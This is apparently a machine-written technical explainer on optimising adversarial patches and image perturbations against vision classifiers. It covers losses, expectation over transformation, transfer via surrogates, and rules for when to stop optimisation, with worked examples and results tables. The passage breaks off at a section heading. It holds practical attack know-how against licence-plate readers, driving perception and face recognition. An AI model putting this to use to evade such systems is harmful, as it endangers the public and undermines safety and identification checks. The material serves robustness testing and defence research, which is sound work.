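# Gradient-based optimisation of adversarial patches and inputs, and when to stop it

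## How an adversarial patch is optimised

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Attackers who work with images may alter every pixel, but they usually change each one too little for a person to notice. An adversarial patch instead confines the change to one region of the image, often a square like a sticker, where the pixels may take any value. The attacker chooses those values so that the model errs wherever the patch appears. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster. Later researchers have aimed patches at software that detects people, reads licence plates or steers robots.

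To set the patch's pixel values, the attacker measures how far the model's answer is from the desired wrong answer, computes how each pixel would have to change to bring it closer, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats the process. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces this approach to 2013, when two research groups independently applied gradient optimisation to an attacker's objective. One gradient computation and the update that follows it make up an iteration. The loop has no natural end, so someone has to supply a stopping rule, the test that determines whether another iteration runs. Published attacks stop at very different points, some after fewer than ten iterations and others after 20,000.

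### The goal and the loss

A classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. A targeted attack tries to make it choose one particular wrong label, such as "cup", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The choice of attack affects how serious the resulting error is. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio remarked in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They therefore also tried attacks that aim at the label with the lowest probability on the clean image.

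The attacker then writes the goal as a loss, a single number that the loop either raises or lowers. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. In a targeted attack, this is the target label, and the attacker lowers the loss. If the target label is "cup", the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

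An untargeted attack has no target label, so the attacker uses the true label and increases its loss instead of decreasing it. This loss is low while the model classifies the input correctly. As it rises, the true label loses probability and the other labels gain it, because the probabilities add up to one. Kurakin and colleagues' targeted and untargeted updates differ only in the label and the sign before the step. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, describe the same switch as changing the label and inverting the loss, so that the loop still descends.

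The targeted loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches one. The true-label loss, by contrast, has no upper limit and can keep rising long after the model has started to answer wrongly, so a rising loss is poor evidence that more iterations are producing more errors.

### Placing the patch

Call the clean image x and the patch p. The attacker also needs a mask M, an array of the same size as the image that holds a 1 wherever the patch will sit and a 0 everywhere else, and a transformation T, which moves, turns, scales or darkens the patch. The patched image is then

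x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·T(p)

with every multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the first term keeps the original photograph, and where M is 1 the second term replaces it with the patch.

The mask has to follow the patch when T moves it. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) apply the same change of perspective to a plain white patch as to the real one, and use the resulting white pixels as the mask. Their patch is a frame around a number plate, so they subtract a second mask covering the plate to keep it visible.

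### The gradient, the step and the clip

The attacker runs the model on x_adv, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel of the patch changed a little. Backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients for a network's weights during training, also computes the gradient for the input efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes only the patch.

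Backpropagation first gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel of the patched image. Multiplying by the mask sets the derivatives outside the patch to zero, and the chain rule through T converts the rest into derivatives with respect to the patch's own pixels. This works because each operation in the compositing formula is differentiable, as Pintor and colleagues note in *ImageNet-Patch*. It also works for three-dimensional objects. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) treats each pixel of a rendered object as a weighted sum of pixels in its surface pattern, plus a constant, so the derivatives are the weights.

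The update is

p ← clip(p − α∇L, 0, 1)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size, which sets how far one update moves the pixels. The minus sign makes the loss go down. Clipping returns any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It is easy to treat this as housekeeping, but without it the loop can settle on values that no screen or printer can produce. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, report exactly this flaw in DPatch, an early patch against object detectors: its creators had not clipped the pattern, so the result was no actual image.

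Attacks that alter the whole image slightly need a tighter clip. The attacker sets a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to each pixel. If pixels range from 0 to 255 and epsilon is 8, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. After each gradient step, the attacker returns the image to the allowed set. This return is called projection, and the repeated procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of a model's resistance. The patch loop is the same procedure with a larger allowed set, since clipping to valid pixel values is also a projection.

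Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α before projection. Other attackers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each pixel based on its past gradients. In *InfraPatch* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, Adam's step size starts at 0.03 and falls to 0.0015 in the last stage. Step sizes and iteration counts are therefore not comparable between different update rules.

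### One image or many

An attacker who can slightly alter a single photograph only needs to find pixel values that make a particular model produce a wrong output for that photograph. The changes don't have to work on any other picture, and the attacker can check whether the attack has worked by running the model on the altered photograph.

A patch is a different matter. It has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen, at angles and in light that nobody can foresee. Brown and colleagues speak of training the patch, and here the word fits. The patch's pixels play the part that weights play in an ordinary model, a collection of photographs serves as training data, and the attacker minimises the average loss over all of it:

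minimise over p: the average, over images x and transformations T, of L((1 − M)·x + M·T(p))

Athalye and colleagues introduced this averaging over transformations, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT). They can't compute the average over every possible rotation and lighting condition, so they estimate its gradient from a fresh random sample at each step. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the label "rifle". Of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and recognised a turtle in 2.

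The attacker decides what range of conditions to include. *Vision Transformers* (2025) describes patches optimised on 5,000 images with rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, contrast between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal, and added shear, brightness changes and noise. Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more kinds of transformation.

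Training over many images and transformations makes it harder to decide when to stop. The measured loss fluctuates because each iteration uses different images and placements, so an easy selection can look like progress. The patch can also overfit, which means that it improves on the images or models used to make it without improving on others. Overfitting is a plausible risk for the patches in *ImageNet-Patch*, which each have 7,500 adjustable numbers (50 by 50 pixels in three colours). Pintor and colleagues optimised each patch on 20 photographs for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the training images. Random rotation and shifting add variety to those photographs but no new scenes.

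### Whose gradients

The attack described so far is a white-box attack, in which the attacker can compute gradients of the target model. NIST's definition also covers knowledge of the training data and the model's settings, but the optimisation loop needs only the gradients.

The gradients of the target model, the one the attacker wants to mislead, are often unavailable because the owner keeps the model private or because part of it has no useful derivative. The attacker then optimises against a surrogate model, which does a similar job and has accessible gradients, and hopes that the result will also mislead the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated self-driving car to stop for a patch on pedestrians' T-shirts. They treated the car's perception model as closed and trained the patch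 on YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, until YOLOv5 detected a stop sign there.

A common way to make a patch more likely to work on the target is to use several surrogates and add up their losses. *ImageNet-Patch* uses AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Its patches also caused errors on other networks, but they produced the chosen label less often there, and almost never on networks trained to resist attack. Using a surrogate makes it harder to decide when to stop, because every quantity inside the loop, including the loss and any check for success, describes the surrogate rather than the target.

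### A patch with two pixels

The optimisation can be worked by hand for a patch with two pixels, p1 and p2. Suppose the model turns them into a target score z = 3p1 − 2p2. The probability of the target label is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the loss is −log σ(z). This is logistic regression, which Goodfellow and colleagues also used as their simplest case. The attacker can lower the loss by brightening the first pixel or darkening the second.

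The gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(z)) times (3, −2), where z is the score and σ(z) is the target probability. Both pixels start at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 and a target probability of 0.622. The gradient is therefore 0.378 times (−3, 2), or about (−1.133, 0.755). With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the patch to (0.613, 0.424), raising the score to 0.99 and the target probability to 0.73.

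| Iteration | p1 | p2 | Score z | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 0.834 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.932 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 2.68 | 0.936 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.953 |

The steps shrink because the factor 1 − σ(z) shrinks as the attack succeeds. At iteration 11 the update would put the first pixel at 1.009, and clipping returns it to 1. After that only the second pixel changes, slowly decreasing until it reaches 0 at iteration 26. The gradient still points outside the allowed range in later iterations, but clipping returns the pixels to 1 and 0 after every step.

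No valid patch can do better than this, because the largest possible score is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.953. A target probability of 0.99 would require a score of about 4.6, so a loop that stops only when it reaches 0.99 will run forever unless the attacker also caps the number of iterations. The attacker can calculate the maximum score beforehand in a two-pixel problem, but not with a real patch and a deep network. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image.

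The right cap on iterations depends on the update rule. If the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, both pixels move by a full 0.1 each time, and the patch reaches the same corner after 5 iterations instead of 26. A cap of 10 iterations would be ample for the sign update but too small for the other, even though the model, the loss and the nominal step size are identical.

### Rules for stopping, and two ways to get it wrong

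The stopping rules in use fall into five groups. The simplest is a fixed budget. Kurakin and colleagues calculate the number of iterations from epsilon before the attack begins, and their formula gives 10 for an epsilon of 8. A success rule ends the loop once the model gives the wrong answer, or gives it with enough confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it would stop the two-pixel attack at iteration 7. A flat-loss rule waits for convergence, when further iterations no longer improve the loss appreciably. With a threshold of 0.002 per iteration, it would stop the same attack at iteration 12, when the probability is 0.937 and could still rise slightly. A repeated-point rule ends the loop when it returns to an input it has already visited, which happens at iteration 27 in the example. Finally, the attacker can keep some images out of the optimisation and stop when the patch's performance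 on those images no longer improves, as Kalidasu and Ganapathy set up for their licence-plate frame.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) combines three stopping rules. Its procedure checks each new point for success, then for repetition, and stops when the iteration budget runs out. Stopping at a repeated point is safe because the same point always gives the same gradient, so the attack would only retrace its path. This doesn't hold for a patch trained with EoT, because the next random placement may send it somewhere new.

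If the tester stops the optimisation too soon, an attack that would have succeeded with more iterations fails, and the tester overestimates the model's robust accuracy (the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under attack). Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, trained patches against a robot-control model that completed 92.4% of its tasks without a patch. With one of these patches in view, the model still completed 91% after 5,000 updates of the patch, so it looked nearly immune. It completed 15.5% after 10,000 updates and 9.5% after 20,000.

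The opposite error is to run the optimisation for too long. For a white-box attack on a single image, this mostly wastes computing time, provided that the loop returns the best input it found rather than the last one, as the general algorithm in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) does. It can do more harm when the result has to work on other images or another model, because the loss on the surrogate may keep falling while the attack on the target gets weaker. A patch designed to hide people, for example, can overfit to one detector in this way.

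## Patches for image classifiers: stopping at a target confidence or a fixed number of passes

In their 2017 paper, Brown and colleagues explain what their toaster patch is optimised for but give no iteration count or stopping rule. The code they released runs for 500 steps when the patch has to fool one classifier and 1,000 when it has to fool five. It prints the loss at regular intervals, but the printed value does not affect the run. At each step, the code cuts the patch to a disc and pastes it at a random position in each of a batch of photographs, turned by up to 22.5 degrees either way and scaled to between a tenth of the image's width and the full width. It then takes one gradient step to raise the average log-probability of "toaster".

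These fixed lengths were enough to produce working patches. When the researchers laid a printed patch on a table next to a banana, the output of VGG16, one of the five classifiers, changed from "banana" at 97% to "toaster" at 99%. They also pasted patches of various sizes at random places in test photographs, 400 for each size. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tests, and a disguised version had to cover about 35%. In the run saved with the code, a disc-shaped patch half as wide as the image, trained on four of the classifiers, made the fifth classify 14 of 16 photographs as "toaster". A picture of a real toaster at the same scale succeeded on 1 of 16, but it was tested against a different classifier.

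### A target confidence and a cap

Other attackers let the model's confidence end the run. Sharma and colleagues present the method common to most patch attacks as a single algorithm with two stopping numbers, a target probability s and a maximum number of iterations n. The algorithm starts from a patch of zeros and counts its updates. The loop should continue while

P(target label) < s and i < n

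where i is the count so far. The survey prints the first condition the wrong way round, so that the loop continues while the probability is at or above s. A fresh patch would normally fail that test, and the loop would end before its first update. The very similar algorithm in *LaVAN* has the test right, repeating until the probability reaches s, but it has no cap.

The target probability keeps the optimisation from stopping when the target label is only narrowly ahead. With 1,000 labels, a classifier can rank "toaster" first at a probability of 0.3, and a slight change in the picture may then be enough to put another label ahead. The cap on passes ends the run when no valid patch can reach the target probability, as with the 0.99 in the two-pixel example. Sharma and colleagues also mention stopping when the objective no longer falls substantially, which could end such a run sooner, but their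 algorithm does not include that test.

Karmon and colleagues optimised patches against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, stopping at a target confidence of 0.9 or after 10,000 iterations. They placed a patch covering about 2% of the pixels near a corner of a photograph and let its values go beyond the range that a screen can show. The target label reached 0.9 confidence in 79% of attempts and was the top label, at any confidence, in 91%. The model gave some wrong label in 98%. More than half of the attempts that reached the cap had therefore produced the target label, but with confidence below 0.9. Whether those count as failures depends on what the attacker wanted from the patch.

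With one photograph and one position, stopping at a target confidence is unambiguous, because the loop checks the probability the attacker cares about and running the model again gives the same number. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a suitable use. To produce 50,000 patched photographs for testing other classifiers, it optimised a toaster patch with a target confidence of 90% and at most 500 iterations for each photograph, saving the images during the process.

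High confidence on one photograph is weak evidence that a patch will work on any other. When Karmon and colleagues shifted their single-image patches by one pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence.

### Five thousand passes without a success check

Pintor and colleagues optimised each patch in *ImageNet-Patch* for 5,000 passes, with no confidence test, and kept the patch produced by the last pass. In each pass, their algorithm adds up the gradients from all 20 training photographs on all three classifiers, then updates the patch once. Each update therefore takes about 60 gradient computations, and a finished patch takes about 300,000.

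Pintor and colleagues then pasted ten finished patches, each with its own target label, into 5,000 test photographs. The table gives results for the three classifiers used in the optimisation and four others. The success rate is the share of predictions that match the patch's target label.

| Classifier | Used in the optimisation | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
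| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist attack | no | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

MobileNet's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, but it predicted the target label on fewer than 2% of images. The target label often still ranked high. GoogLeNet had it among its ten most likely labels on 48% of images.

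*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) retested the same patches on ten classifiers, including newer designs. The success rate was 7.0% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 0.7% on two transformer models, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, whose accuracy fell by about 2 points. Adding random Gaussian noise to the patched images raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 27.7% with no further optimisation of the patch. A low success rate can therefore result from the test conditions, not just from unfinished optimisation.

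It is hard to tell whether 5,000 passes was a good choice, because the success rates were measured only on the finished patches. A patch may have needed more passes, or it may have overfitted to its 20 photographs before the end. Stopping at a target confidence might not have helped. Even on the classifiers used to make them, the patches produced the target label on at most 61% of test images, so a loop set to stop at an average confidence of 0.9 on such images would probably have run until its cap.

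### What an iteration count measures

Far fewer iterations can be enough when each photograph gets its own patch. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ordinary classifiers to show how vulnerable they are before presenting a defence. They picked five random locations in each photograph, ran 500 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.05 at each location, and kept the best result. With a patch covering 3% of the pixels, ResNet-50 was wrong on 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried only five locations to save computing time, but a longer attack could hardly have raised the error rate. For the defended models they relied on a mathematical proof covering every possible patch, so that result doesn't depend on an iteration count.

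Fooling a classifier trained to resist patches can take far more optimisation than fooling an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained classifiers on patched images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They generated the training patches with 25 iterations each. Their low-computation test used 50 iterations and 3 restarts. It started from three different random patches and counted the model as fooled if any of them worked.

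In a test with randomly placed patches, an ordinary classifier was wrong on 96.9% of images after 10 iterations. A classifier trained on randomly placed patches was wrong on 16.4% after 10 iterations, 16.7% after 25 and 16.8% after 50. Its error then rose to 18.1% at 100 iterations, 37.9% at 500 and 57.2% at 1,000, although the attack had appeared to converge by 50.

Against this classifier, a few long runs worked better than many short ones. Three runs of 1,000 iterations produced an error of 57.2%, while thirty runs of 100, with the same total number of gradient steps, produced 33.0%. Against a classifier trained only on patches of random colours, the short runs produced the higher error (99.4%, compared with 97.5% for the long runs), so the better setting depends on the model. Rao and colleagues used both settings in their main evaluation and took the worst result for each image.

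They also let the patch move. At each iteration, the full version of their search tries shifting it by two pixels in each of four directions and makes whichever move raises the loss most, if any does. This takes four extra runs of the model per iteration, so an attacker limited to 50 runs can do 50 iterations at a fixed location but only 10 with the full search. Searching helped in training, where their most resistant CIFAR-10 classifier learned from patches placed this way. Its error was 24.4% in the low-compute test against moving patches and 45.1% in the main evaluation.

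| Attack | The patch has to work on | Updates per run | Runs | Gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, one classifier | any photograph | 500 | 1 | one batch |
| Pintor and colleagues | any photograph | 5,000 | 1 | about 60 |
| Karmon and colleagues, single image | one photograph, one position | up to 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | one photograph | 500 | 5 | 1 |
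| Rao and colleagues, low-cost test | one photograph | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Rao and colleagues, main evaluation | one photograph | 100 and 1,000 | 30 and 3 | 1 |

The two entries of 500 are hard to compare without knowing which photographs and locations the updates used. Xiang and colleagues spent all 500 updates on one photograph at one location. A universal patch has to work on any photograph, so its updates are spread over many. Karmon and colleagues, who also made universal patches, drew one of 100 training photographs and a random location at each iteration. In 500 iterations, this would use each photograph about five times, at five of the more than 66,000 positions where the patch fits. An update that helps on one photograph can also undo progress on another, because the same patch is applied to all of them.

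### When one good batch ends the run

A confidence rule is much less reliable for a universal patch, because the loop measures confidence on the photographs and positions it has just drawn, and the result can change sharply between steps. In the log from Brown and colleagues' code, the loss for the patch against Inception v3 was 2.10 at step 350, 0.13 at step 400 and 2.41 at step 450. These losses correspond to typical target probabilities of about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.09. A rule that stopped at 0.85 would have ended the run at step 400, or at an earlier unlogged step, and counted the patch as a success.

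The draw probably explains most of the swing, although the patch was also changing. The disc covers less than 1% of the image at the smallest scale and nearly 80% at the largest. The patch trained on another classifier, Xception, produced "toaster" on 15 of 16 photographs with the disc fixed at half the image's width, even though its last printed loss, about 50 updates earlier, was 2.35, which suggested failure.

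A patch of a given size works better in some positions than in others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested the "plate" patch from *ImageNet-Patch* at a grid of positions across ImageNet photographs. At a random position, it made ResNet-50 misclassify 39% of the photographs that the model otherwise classified correctly. For 84% of photographs, at least one position worked. These figures imply that, on photographs where the patch can fool the model, it does so at a little under half of the positions on average.

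Such variation can end a run early. Suppose that a patch gives the target a probability of 0.98 on 70% of random draws and 0.05 on the rest, for a true average of about 0.70. The attacker uses batches of eight photographs and stops when a batch averages at least 0.9. Seven draws at 0.98 and one at 0.05 average only 0.86, so all eight must be at 0.98. The chance of that is 0.7 to the power of 8, or 5.8%. If the patch did not change, the run would stop after about 17 iterations on average, with a 95% chance of stopping within 50. The attacker would then record a confidence of 0.98 for a patch that fails on 30% of draws.

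Karmon and colleagues guarded against this by waiting until the target probability had been at least 0.9 for 30 iterations in a row. This rule is much stricter, since a patch that succeeds on 70% of draws would almost never meet it by luck, but it still doesn't guarantee 0.9 on new images. They tested the finished patches in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs not used in the optimisation. Patches restricted to valid pixel values reached 0.9 in only 28.3% of these tests, although the target was the top label in 74.1%.

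Overfitting to the 100 training photographs may explain part of that gap, but the corner also seems to be a difficult position. The patches with unrestricted values reached 0.9 in 43% of the corner tests, but at 83% of positions when the researchers moved them across the whole image. Luck could also contribute. If draws are independent, a patch that succeeds 83% of the time will produce a run of 30 successes about once every 1,600 iterations, which is not long for training a universal patch.

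A better remedy is to keep a few hundred photographs out of the training batches for the stopping test, fix the position, angle and size of the patch in each, and periodically measure the average confidence on this set. In the example above, the average over a batch of eight has a standard error of 0.15, so 0.9 is only 1.3 standard errors above the true value. With 400 photographs the standard error is 0.02, and a false stop becomes practically impossible. Because the set never changes, any difference between two checks comes from the patch. Checking 400 photographs every 50 iterations adds an average of eight runs of the model per iteration and no extra gradients.

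Software for this already exists. The research library attribench has a function that reports a patch's mean loss and success rate over a whole data set, although its training loop runs for a set number of epochs. Brown and colleagues' code also has a function that scores a patch, on 400 images by default, but they used it only after training. The attacker also needs a cap on the number of passes, or a test for lack of improvement such as Kalidasu and Ganapathy's early stopping on validation loss.

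### Stopping in recent work

Recent papers on classifier patches still tend to fix the number of iterations in advance, but that number varies widely. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports an attack of 100 Adam steps per image at one random location. *MRCert* (2026), which also concerns a defence with guarantees, uses 80 random starts of 150 iterations each, or 12,000 iterations per image. Its step size of 0.05 lets a pixel go from black to white in 20 iterations, so a pixel can cross the whole range several times in each start.

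Both papers also report certified results, which hold for any patch of the permitted size, so an attack that stops too soon can't inflate them. The traffic-sign attack has a further limit, since it optimises its patches only to maximise the loss of the undefended classifier.

Kimhi et al. and Kumar and Agarwal reused the *ImageNet-Patch* patches without running any optimisation themselves, so they also relied on the 2022 decision to stop after 5,000 passes. If that number was too low or too high, the error affects both sets of results.

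*InfraPatch* is an exception because it checks for success while searching for a position. The attack tries up to five random positions in turn, giving each a fresh patch and ten updates. If a patch achieves the target, the search ends. If all five fail, the attack continues from the most promising position for at most 290 more updates and can stop as soon as the model gives the target answer. The total can therefore range from 10 updates for an easy image to 340 for a hard one. The weak point is choosing a position after only ten updates, because one where the loss falls slowly at first might have done best in a longer run.

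## Attacks on a single image: stopping at success, at a margin or when the loss levels off

A patch can be conspicuous, but an attack that alters a whole photograph usually has to go unnoticed. An extra iteration may therefore strengthen the attack but make the change too noticeable. Stopping as soon as the image fools the model is also risky, because a slight disturbance may then be enough to make the attack fail.

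The decision boundary, the set of images on which the model's two leading labels tie, illustrates the trade-off. The original photograph lies on one side, and the attack has to move it to the other. The attacker can stop just after the image crosses, continue until it is some distance past the boundary, or wait until the loss stops falling, wherever the image is by then.

### Stopping at the first success

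Many attacks never check whether they have succeeded. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard versions of PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, three software libraries for testing models, always run the full number of iterations. For most images on which PGD succeeds, it needs only a small fraction of those iterations, although a few images need thousands.

*PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added a success check, called Adaptive Early Stop, to keep the change as small as possible. The attack can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, and spreads this budget over 100 steps that start tiny and grow steadily. If the steps grow in equal increments, the first moves each pixel by about 0.0016 of a level and the last by about 0.16. Image files normally store whole levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears when the attacker saves the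 image. Even a pixel that moves in the same direction every time doesn't reach half a level until step 25.

For this reason, success in the early iterations doesn't count. After each step, the attack rounds a copy of the image to whole levels and compares it with the original photograph. If the two are identical, the loop continues. Once they differ, the attack runs the model on the rounded copy and stops if the model gives a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the target label. Whenever the loop continues, the next step starts from the unrounded image, so fractions of a level can keep adding up. The published pseudo-code reverses the untargeted test, so it would stop while the label was still correct.

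The attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 test photographs, after 34 iterations on average, and changed pixels by at most one level. On WideResNet-50 it took 27 iterations on average, so it must have succeeded on most photographs at one of the first few checks.

To separate the effect of the success check from that of the growing steps, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-50 with a budget of 2 levels. The table gives the size of the change as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures closeness to the original in decibels, and higher values mean a less visible change.

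| Version of the attack | Average iterations | Success rate | Size of change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 iterations | 10 | 100% | 2.53 | 43.7 |
| PGD, 100 iterations | 100 | 100% | 2.44 | 44.0 |
| PGD with growing steps | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 | 47.0 |
| PGD with early stop | 9.9 | 100% | 1.60 | 47.8 |
| PGD with both | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 | 53.3 |

Compared with 100 iterations of ordinary PGD, the success check alone cut the number of iterations by 90% and the size of the change to the image by a third. Ordinary PGD also succeeded every time with 10 iterations, so a shorter fixed run saves about as many. But it left a change more than 1.5 times as large as the early-stopping version did with almost the same number of iterations. The check lets the attack stop sooner on easy photographs instead of running equally long on all of them.

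Adding growing steps to the check raises the average to 56 iterations, because with a budget of 2, rounding erases the change until about iteration 50. However, the image approaches the boundary in very small steps, so it hardly overshoots. The order of the steps also affects the size of the change. When Li and colleagues went back to a budget of 8 and made the steps shrink instead of grow, the attack again took about 34 iterations, but the change grew from 0.89 to 1.03.

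An image that stops right at one model's boundary is likely to fail on other models, which is closer to the usual sense of overfitting. Li and colleagues instead compare going further past the boundary to overfitting, which is misleading in that sense.

The attack on such an image is also easy to undo. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) takes an image that a detector has flagged as adversarial and raises the loss for the model's current label, step by step, until the label changes. Like the attack, the method stops as soon as it succeeds, and it needs neither the original photograph nor its label. It works because the nearest boundary is usually the one that the attack has just crossed.

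They tested the method on three image collections, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and collection. The repair recovered the original label for 94% to 100% of examples from DeepFool, an attack that moves the image towards the nearest boundary and stops once it is across. Closeness to the boundary may not fully explain this, because the repair also worked on 92% to 99.9% of examples made with a single gradient step, which tends to leave larger changes.

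### Asking for a margin

An attacker who wants a sturdier result can require the target label to win by a set amount. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built this requirement into the loss. They work with logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before it converts them into probabilities. If Z(x')_i is the logit of label i for the altered image x', and t is the target label, their loss is

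f(x') = max( max{Z(x')_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x')_t , −κ )

The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the strongest rival over the target. It is positive while the rival is ahead, zero on the decision boundary and negative beyond it. The outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below −κ, so the loss goes flat once the target leads by κ. The attack then minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c·f(x')

where the first term is the squared size of the change and c sets how much weight the loss gets against it.

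A one-variable example shows the effect of κ. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d gives the target a lead of 2d − 4, so the image crosses the boundary at d = 2. With κ = 0 the loss is flat from there on and moving further only adds to the first term, so the best choice is d = 2, provided that c is at least 2. With κ = 6 the loss keeps falling until the lead reaches 6, at d = 5. The best choice is then d = 5, a change two and a half times as large, provided that c is at least 5. If c stayed at 2, the attack would settle on the boundary whatever the value of κ, so the search for c should count an attempt as successful only if it reaches the full margin. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) defines its confidence setting in this way, as the margin between logits that an attack needs to succeed.

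κ changes the loss but doesn't end the loop. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 iterations for each, although 92% of the time the optimiser came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 iterations. But reaching the margin is an obvious point to stop, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes κ as a "best-case stopping criterion". It also warns that with κ = 0 any slight further change may restore the original label.

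Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks because they wanted the smallest possible change. Rounding to whole brightness levels could then weaken the result, so where necessary they repaired it by changing one pixel at a time. Li and colleagues' attack doesn't need this repair because it tests the rounded copy inside the optimisation loop.

They used larger margins to test transfer. They trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, each on half of the training data, and optimised adversarial examples against one of them. The share that also fooled the other rose steadily as the margin, κ, increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second classifier was trained with defensive distillation, a method intended to resist attacks, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

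These values can't be carried over directly to another model, because κ is measured in the logits of the model under attack. Distillation made the logits much larger, with absolute values that summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary network. A lead of 20 is therefore very large on the ordinary network and small on the distilled one.

A target probability also sets a margin, but the 0.9 that several patch attacks use guarantees a logit lead of only 2.2 over the strongest rival class. An attacker can't get a much larger lead by raising the threshold, because the probability soon nears its maximum of 1. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, followed 1,000 examples through 100 iterations of two attacks on ResNet-50. The model's confidence reached almost 100% after a few iterations, while the largest logit kept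 rising.

In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe software that alters people's own photographs so that face recognition fails to identify them. The models they studied compare faces by distance, so their κ is a difference between distances, not logits. They optimised the changes on one research model and tested them on another, using 90 pairings of ten celebrities. The changes fooled the second model more often as κ increased, and also more often after 800 iterations than after 100.

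The setting with more iterations also allowed 15 search steps instead of 8, for up to 12,000 updates rather than 800, so a better-chosen c may explain part of the gain. Multiplying the finished change by a constant affected transfer more than raising κ did and required no further iterations, but it makes the change more visible.

A margin can also be too large. Ozbulak and colleagues found that heavily optimised examples are easy to detect because their logits are far above those of any genuine photograph. They set a threshold for each label from the spread of its logits on genuine images, and a suitably high threshold flagged no genuine images in their data. This test only catches examples with very large margins, since an example with a moderate margin can have ordinary logits.

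### Waiting for the loss to level off

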